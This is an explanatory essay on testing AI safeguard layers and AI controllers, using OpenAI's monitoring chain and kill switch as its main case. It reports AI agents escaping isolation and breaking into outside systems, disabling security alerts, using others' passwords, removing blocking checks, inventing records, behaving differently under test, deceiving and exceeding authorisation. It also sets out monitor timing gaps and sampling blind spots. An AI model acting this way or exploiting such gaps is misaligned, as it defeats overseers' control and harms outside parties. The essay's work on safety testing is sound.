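Supporters of a full retest at every update argue that, without a dependency trace, nobody can tell which behaviours a change has affected or justify leaving any untested. The GPT-4o update also shows that changes can pass tests separately and still fail when combined. Much of the retesting takes little effort, since a computer can run thousands of behavioural tests overnight.

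Opponents reply that the expensive parts, such as expert testing, clinical studies and trials on real equipment, can take weeks, during which a known fault stays in service. Suppose a model that advises on medicine doses gives five dangerous answers a day. Its maker has a correction that would stop them. A full retest takes 30 days and a short one takes two:

- extra dangerous answers while waiting = 5 × 28 = 140
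- chance that the short test misses a new fault that the full one would find = 5%
- break-even = 140 / 0.05 = 2,800 dangerous answers

The short test is the better choice unless a new fault would cause more than 2,800 dangerous answers, on average, before staff withdrew the update. With good monitoring and a quick rollback, a fault is unlikely to cause that many. For an AI controller whose first wrong command could destroy a plant, waiting is better by the same calculation, because rollback would come too late.

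Sometimes the owner can avoid this choice by switching off the faulty function, narrowing the system's permissions or returning to an earlier version that passed its tests. This stops the harm while the full retest goes ahead. OpenAI's rollback worked this way. This approach would not work if every earlier version had the same fault, or if patients could not do without the device.

Waiting for approval also causes part of the delay. Under the FDA's predetermined change control plans, a manufacturer can release a planned correction without a new submission as soon as it passes the required tests. Urgent corrections are often unplanned, and the plans don't cover unplanned corrections.

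Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering going further for generative AI and has asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's response, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), warns that rules poorly calibrated "in either direction" could delay patients' access to useful devices. The Chamber, a business federation, represents device manufacturers and AI developers, who would bear the cost of stricter rules, but its concern is still legitimate because delay can harm patients.

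"Full" is also hard to define for a model that accepts any request. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA's staff consider testing every conceivable input impractical. They are exploring an assessment modelled on how doctors qualify, with a broad examination of knowledge and safe behaviour followed by evidence from real or realistic clinical work. That evidence could come from shadow operation.

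In practice, a full retest means repeating every test the owner already has. This would not have stopped the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It would also have missed Anthropic's serving faults, which the company's existing evaluations could not detect. An owner who repeats the whole suite at every update still needs people to ask what the change might have affected that no existing test measures.

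## Should AI control layers be tested end to end before deployment?

An AI controller can go through most of the same commissioning steps as an ordinary controller, because engineers can create the demands and measure how the equipment responds. An AI safeguard layer is harder to test because it has to respond to misbehaviour by another AI system, which a test team cannot produce as reliably as it can raise a vessel to 21 bar with nitrogen.

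### Commissioning an AI controller

Suppose a company wants to commission the AI that drives the warehouse truck. The work usually has four stages, each of which replaces something simulated with something real:

| Stage | What is real | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The AI model | Wrong decisions across many layouts, loads and floors | Delays, wiring, and anything missing from the simulator |
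| Hardware-in-the-loop test | The model, its computer and the signals between them | Slow responses, overloaded processors, lost messages | Real sensors, brakes and people |
| Shadow operation | Also the sensors and the warehouse, while a person drives | Glare, dust and unexpected obstacles | The effect of the AI's own commands |
| Test on the target equipment | Everything | Faults in how the AI, truck, staff and protection work together | Situations too rare or dangerous to create |

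A simulator can run thousands of scenarios overnight. By the formula for failure-free tests, 30,000 runs without a collision would support a claim of fewer than 1 collision in 10,000 runs, if the simulated runs resemble real ones. They may not, and the test is especially weak if the AI learned to drive in the same simulator. If the simulated floor has more grip than the real one, the AI will have learned to brake too late, and the simulated test will not show it. The team can check the simulator against stopping distances measured on the real truck.

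In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the AI runs on the computer it will use in the truck, while a simulator supplies the sensor signals and calculates how the truck would move. The simulator has to run in real time, because an ordinary simulation can pause while the AI computes its next command, which hides delays. If the AI needs 0.05 seconds on an office computer but 0.3 seconds on the truck's computer, a truck moving at 4 metres per second travels an extra metre before it responds. The Ariane 5 project gave up a test of this kind when it replaced the real guidance units with a software model.

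Tests on the real truck should begin in an empty aisle at low speed, after the team has tested the separate stopping system. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Unitree H1 humanoid robot lost control and damaged equipment during a test in July 2025. If the team first tries the emergency stop when the truck loses control, it can't be sure the stop will work.

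Yang and colleagues want engineers to validate the hardware, software, control policy and contact with people together, in simulation and in reality. They describe a self-driving taxi in San Francisco that dragged a pedestrian. Its perception software misclassified the situation, and its planning software then pulled the car over when it should have stayed still. The planner could have passed a test on its own, because pulling over may have been the right response to the situation as the perception software had classified it. The case also shows that a "safe state" depends on circumstances, since pulling over is usually safer than stopping in traffic, but not when a person is under the car.

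Acceptance limits for an AI controller should mostly concern what the equipment does, since several commands may be acceptable. For the truck, the team might require no contact with obstacles, a response within 0.1 seconds on the truck's own computer, and no more than one intervention by the protective monitor in 100 hours. The team should record each intervention as a test exception even though nothing went wrong, because the risk of an accident rises in proportion to how often the monitor has to intervene.

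### OpenAI's safeguards after July 2026

The most detailed public account of an AI safeguard layer comes from OpenAI, which rebuilt its own after two incidents. In July 2026, AI agents OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had monitors for misaligned behaviour, or behaviour the company does not intend, but they were not active in those tests, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*. In September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have had no connection. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

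OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, another can prevent the harm, limit it or alert staff. OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during training, when it knows least about how a model will behave. After release, when the model has wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's own alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. OpenAI evaluates the safeguards as well as the model at each stage. It also has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape the isolation.

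Monitoring happens in steps so that the most resource-intensive checks cover only suspicious cases. For some traffic, simple classifiers first check for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions. If it finds something suspicious, an AI investigator reconstructs what happened, and for sensitive work another automated step compares the agent's transcript with network records before the system alerts a person.

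OpenAI stops models with the system described in its *Control Room*. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job receives an identification number. Before a model produces any output for a job, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job may continue. Once somebody orders a stop, Control Room refuses further requests from that job. OpenAI put the check in this software because it is more uniform than research code, which is scattered and changes often. If Control Room fails, the models produce nothing because they don't get permission. The pressure channels at Turkey Point likewise trip when they lose power.

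### What the published times leave out

OpenAI and the press have published times for several parts of this chain. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors flagged the September event within 15 minutes and that a person began to review it three minutes later. Control Room, which came later, ends a model's output at most 35 seconds after it receives an order. Together:

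- event to flag = 15 minutes
- flag to start of human review = 3 minutes
- order to end of output = 35 seconds
- total = 18 minutes 35 seconds

According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the September run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff were unsure whether it should have. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, which is at least eight times the total above.

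The sum's main omission is the time a reviewer needs, after opening an alert, to understand it, decide what to do and give the order. None of the published times covers this. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes a rule that would limit the delay. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company halts the work. For the September event, with Control Room in place and the 30 minutes starting at the flag, the worst case under this rule would be 15 minutes + 30 minutes + 35 seconds, or about 46 minutes.

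That rule protects people only if the stop works when nobody intervenes, and the automatic stop failed in September. The monitor had raised its flag and a person had acknowledged it, so separate tests of detection and alerting would have passed. In an integrated test, testers could have sent a staged event through the same chain, told the reviewer to do nothing, and timed how long the job kept running. This would probably have exposed the problem in an afternoon. The September failure is the clearest evidence so far that AI safeguard layers need integrated tests, although it is only one event.

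A system may also remain unsafe after the model's output stops. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the research process may keep running after Control Room has cut off the model. A program the agent started earlier could still be copying files, and a password it sent elsewhere would still work. Somebody has to find and remove these leftovers, and the 35 seconds do not include that work.

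The detection times also cover only events that the monitors caught, so missed events cannot raise the average. And one success is little evidence about the next attempt. By the formula used earlier for development methods, an observer who knows only that a monitor was fast enough in its one trial should put the chance that it will be fast enough in the next at (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or two in three.

OpenAI also replayed recorded activity from the July incident through its new monitors, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left isolation. That was more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face, so staff would have had ample time to act. The replay used real misbehaviour, which is hard to stage. But OpenAI expanded the monitors after the incident, when its engineers knew what kind of behaviour to catch. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an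 independent check of the result. The replay also tested only the part of the chain up to the alert.

### A commissioning test for the whole chain

As with the pressure vessel, the acceptance limits should come from how quickly harm could occur. Suppose the hazard analysts at a hypothetical AI company conclude that an agent outside its permitted network could do irreversible damage in 60 minutes. The company divides that time among the links of the chain and keeps 10 minutes as a margin:

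| Link | Clock starts | Clock stops | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The staged event begins, according to the test team's own log | The monitor raises a flag | 20 minutes |
| Alert | Flag | A named responder acknowledges it | 5 minutes, day or night |
| Human decision | Acknowledgement | The responder orders a stop or records why none is needed | 15 minutes, after which the job stops automatically |
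| Stop | Order, or end of the 15 minutes | Last output from the model | 1 minute |
| Safe state | Last output | No leftover program, open connection or working password | 9 minutes |

The test team needs its own log because a monitor that misses an event cannot record when the event began. The team should also measure the whole chain in a single run, rather than add up results from separate runs, because the gap in the September incident was between links that each worked.

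A script can stage most events, such as attempts to open a forbidden connection, read a file outside its permissions, or use a password planted as bait. Replays of earlier incidents add more realistic cases. If the monitor catches 59 out of 59 staged events within 20 minutes, the company can claim with 95% confidence that it would catch at least 95% of events of the same kinds in time. To claim at least 99% with the same confidence, the monitor would have to catch about 300 out of 300. These numbers are practical because tests that end when the monitor flags the event can run automatically. Tests that involve people take longer, and a company may manage only a few dozen.

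When an event begins can change the test result, as it did with the stroke test in the chemical plant. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* reports that OpenAI's reviewer checks frontier training runs and employees' coding agents at the end of each turn and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory. The company is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart. If checks were exactly 30 minutes apart, an event could wait anywhere from almost no time to nearly 30 minutes, depending on how soon before the next check it occurred. A company using this schedule would exceed its own 20-minute limit about a third of the time, even if reviews were instant. Tests would not reveal this if the team always staged events shortly before a check.

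NDTV reports that Control Room's 35-second delay comes from a cache, which stores recent permissions so that the software doesn't have to check them again for every request. The delay should therefore be longest when the order arrives just after the software has stored a new permission, and the test should deliberately create that case.

Some traffic at OpenAI passes through the simple classifiers before it reaches the reviewer. Because the classifiers may miss unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag. This helps catch frequent faults, but if the classifiers always miss a certain kind of event, each occurrence has a 95% chance of going unreviewed, and it would take 59 occurrences for the reviewer to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. OpenAI skips the classifiers for frontier training runs and its employees' coding agents.

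Further runs should cover faults in the safeguards themselves:

- the first responder does not answer
- two alerts arrive together
- the reviewer model is unavailable
- the stop service loses power or its network connection
- an engineer has put part of the monitoring into a test or maintenance mode
- the agent tries to turn off the alert

The last of these has happened. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that a user had told not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications, so it disabled security alerts. It apparently did not intend to hide anything. The alerts depended on something the agent could change, so one mistake could both cause an incident and disable the warning. Testing the alerts with no agent running would not have found this problem.

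The company also needs a limit for false alarms. If a monitor reviews 200,000 agent sessions a day and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000, it raises 200 false alerts. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them takes 50 hours of staff time a day. If staff fall behind, the automatic stop will interrupt harmless work, and researchers will press for a looser rule. CIOL reports that OpenAI has not disclosed how often it has used Control Room to stop jobs or how many of those stops followed false alerts.

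### Five mismatches with classical testing

Mirto and colleagues identify five assumptions of classical software testing that AI agents break:

| Mismatch | What classical testing assumes | What happens with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Determinacy | The same test gives the same result | Random variation and changing tools lead to different sequences of actions |
| Decomposition | Tests of parts, with a limited set of integration tests, support claims about the whole | Many failures come from how the planner, memory, tools and users interact |
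| Specification | Requirements state the correct output for each input | Goals such as "use tools safely" are incomplete and depend on context |
| Environment | Testers can hold the surroundings fixed | Outside services, data and people keep changing |
| Time | A system that was correct before release stays correct | Behaviour drifts with memory, updates and new ways of working |

The last mismatch has received the least attention, with only 14 of the survey's 262 papers addressing it. Nearly 80% of the papers date from 2025 or 2026, so researchers have had little time to study long-term drift. The papers were also selected by a single reviewer. The low count is better evidence of neglect than of any limit on what researchers could do.

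These mismatches are a strong argument against relying on tests of separate components, but a weaker one against integrated tests. Mirto and colleagues say they are describing a simplified, component-focused kind of testing, and the engineers who commission nuclear plants do not make all of its assumptions. The mismatches mostly change how a team should write the test. The team has to repeat runs, set limits on the range of acceptable results, follow whole tasks instead of single answers, and renew the evidence after release.

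The missing specification is the most serious of the five. Nobody can list everything a general-purpose agent should never do, so no test can show that a monitor would recognise all of it. OpenAI accepts that it cannot put a model in every possible environment. One partial remedy is to give other AI agents large amounts of computing power to search for misbehaviour. These agents alter the model's tasks and surroundings, adapting each attempt to how the model responded to the last. They have found models using other people's passwords, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing records to replace lost ones. OpenAI can also see whether its safeguards detect and contain the failures these agents provoke, so the search supplies new cases for the integrated test.

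The rest of the chain does have a specification. The model must stop producing output for the job within one minute of an order to stop. This is as clear as the requirement for a pump, and it stays the same whatever the model can do.

### Models that recognise a test

A pressure channel responds the same way whether the pressure comes from a hand pump or a real accident, but an AI model may behave differently from how it would in real use if it detects that it is being tested. Researchers call this detection "evaluation awareness".

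End-to-end testing of AI control layers before deployment has become common. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of its Claude models. An AI investigator read the model's internal activity in each audit transcript, and an AI judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour.

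OpenAI found that models which reason a lot about what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one would expect a model to behave better when it recognises a test. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though the absolute rates were wrong.

In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 also unexpectedly attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with its task, during a cybersecurity evaluation at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, recreated the evaluation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It often attacked even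 in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The institute's researchers therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated. The incident also shows that testing a capable agent can be hazardous, so the team needs working containment and a stop rule before it begins.

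Repeating a test does not correct for evaluation awareness. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but in only 1% of those it recognises as tests, and it recognises 40% of the tests:

- measured rate = 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 1% = 6.4%

Ten thousand runs would measure the 6.4% very precisely, but the true rate in service would still be 10%, so the team would have to make the tests harder to recognise. OpenAI does this partly by starting from real conversations with identifying details removed, though mistakes in simulated tool replies can still reveal that it is a test. An environment that seemed realistic to one model may also be obviously artificial to the next.

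AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) adds that, according to the same research, models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored. A monitor that passes its commissioning test against one model may therefore do worse against a later one, even if nobody has changed the monitor.

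Behavioural tests remain worth running because they can be realistic enough to reveal serious problems. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi recounts how OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to exceed what users had authorised. But such tests do not reveal every problem. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model built for long tasks whose first limited use by employees exposed failures that existing evaluations had missed. The company paused access, wrote new evaluations, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access. Failing a behavioural test is therefore a stronger reason to stop than passing one is to go ahead.

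### What a team can test without the model's cooperation

Evaluation awareness affects some links of the chain much more than others. A team can use a script to send a forbidden request or a false alert as often as it likes, and the equipment that carries the alert handles it the same way whether or not a script sent it.

| Link | Does the result depend on how the guarded model behaves? | Test that does not need the model |
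|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Partly, because a more capable model may find a gap that others missed | Try every forbidden route with a script, then let other models search for more |
| Detection | Heavily, if the model can disguise what it does | Staged events and replays, which show only that the monitor catches known behaviour |
| Alert | Only if the model can interfere with it | Send a false flag at different times of day |
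| Human decision | Only if the model can mislead the reviewer | Unannounced drills with realistic evidence |
| Stop | Hardly, if the stop works outside the job | Order a stop on a harmless job, and switch off the stop service |
| Safe state | Partly, because the model determines what it leaves behind | Plant a running program, a scheduled task and a copied password, then see whether staff find them |

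Replays have an advantage here because the misalignment monitors were off when the July agents acted, so the agents could not have been adjusting their behaviour to those monitors. The recording therefore fairly shows how agents behaved without the monitors, but not how a later model would behave with them.

People also respond differently when they know they are being tested. Turkey Point's crews may have been quicker than usual in the simulator runs just after the sequencer fault was discovered. Reviewers who expect a drill will probably also be quick, so a company should run some drills without warning, including at night and during busy periods.

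A simple calculation shows how much these tests can achieve. Suppose a monitor misses 20% of serious events because the model disguises them, and the rest of the chain fails half the time because nobody has tried it:

- chance that the protection fails = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%

If integrated tests and repairs reduce the second failure rate to 1%, the total falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01, or 20.8%. This is a large improvement for a few weeks of work, but further drills could remove at most another 0.8 percentage points. To reduce the total further, the company would need a better monitor, stronger isolation or narrower permissions for the agent.

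Narrower permissions help most when the agent could do harm quickly. A chain that includes a 15-minute human decision cannot prevent an action that takes one second, such as deleting a database. Protection against such actions has to block the command before it runs, as a Simplex switch does. The team can test that block by sending the forbidden command.

### What laboratories, evaluators and researchers want

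OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour. According to Raj, the company already requires an approved safety case for every research job in which an AI agent acts.

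Safety cases and companies' safety plans can include integrated tests but do not have to. A plan can commit a company to monitoring its models, but only a test record can show that an alert leads to a stop. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses 12 companies' plans on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, observes that new laws increasingly use these plans to hold companies to account.

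Outside evaluators have begun to examine the safeguards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November 2026. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study models' inner workings during training. Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it.

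thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims that Apollo will examine:

- training did not reward models for subverting their developers
- demanding tests do not provoke subversion
- models have not attempted it during use inside the company
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it

None of Apollo's four claims goes beyond detection to whether a person would respond to an alert in time or whether the job would then stop, though METR's study of monitoring may go further. Responding in time and stopping the job were the weak points in September. They are also the easiest steps for an outsider to test, since a drill requires no judgement about what a model intends.

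Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions. thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they will not have the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. For a commissioning test, it matters whether the evaluators can choose the kind of event to stage and when to stage it, and whether they can publish a failed result.

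More than 100 people from AI developers, government institutes, universities and civil society in 13 countries contributed to a consensus on safety research from a May 2026 meeting in Singapore. Its ten principles for managing AI agents include validating a deployment, checking an agent while it runs and being able to interrupt it. The contributors regard some principles as well established and others, especially for groups of interacting agents, as open research problems. They also want evaluations that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and ways to verify the AI systems that companies use to supervise other AI systems. The consensus sets research priorities, not policy, so it does not oblige any company to run an integrated test, but the contributors say that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents.

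The AI industry may set common acceptance limits itself. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. Companies would know best which limits are practical, but they would also have a reason to choose limits their current systems already meet.

Safeguards take substantial resources, some of them on an ongoing basis. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* puts the extra computing for OpenAI's expanded monitoring at about 20%. Integrated tests would add staff time and interrupt some research. Finding gaps in safeguards already in use has also been disruptive. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models due for release, and the September incident led to the further 11-day pause.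 Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company expects to need more pauses as new problems emerge. A drill that halts one harmless job for an hour is much less disruptive, and a company can repeat it whenever it changes the monitor, the stop mechanism or the model they guard.
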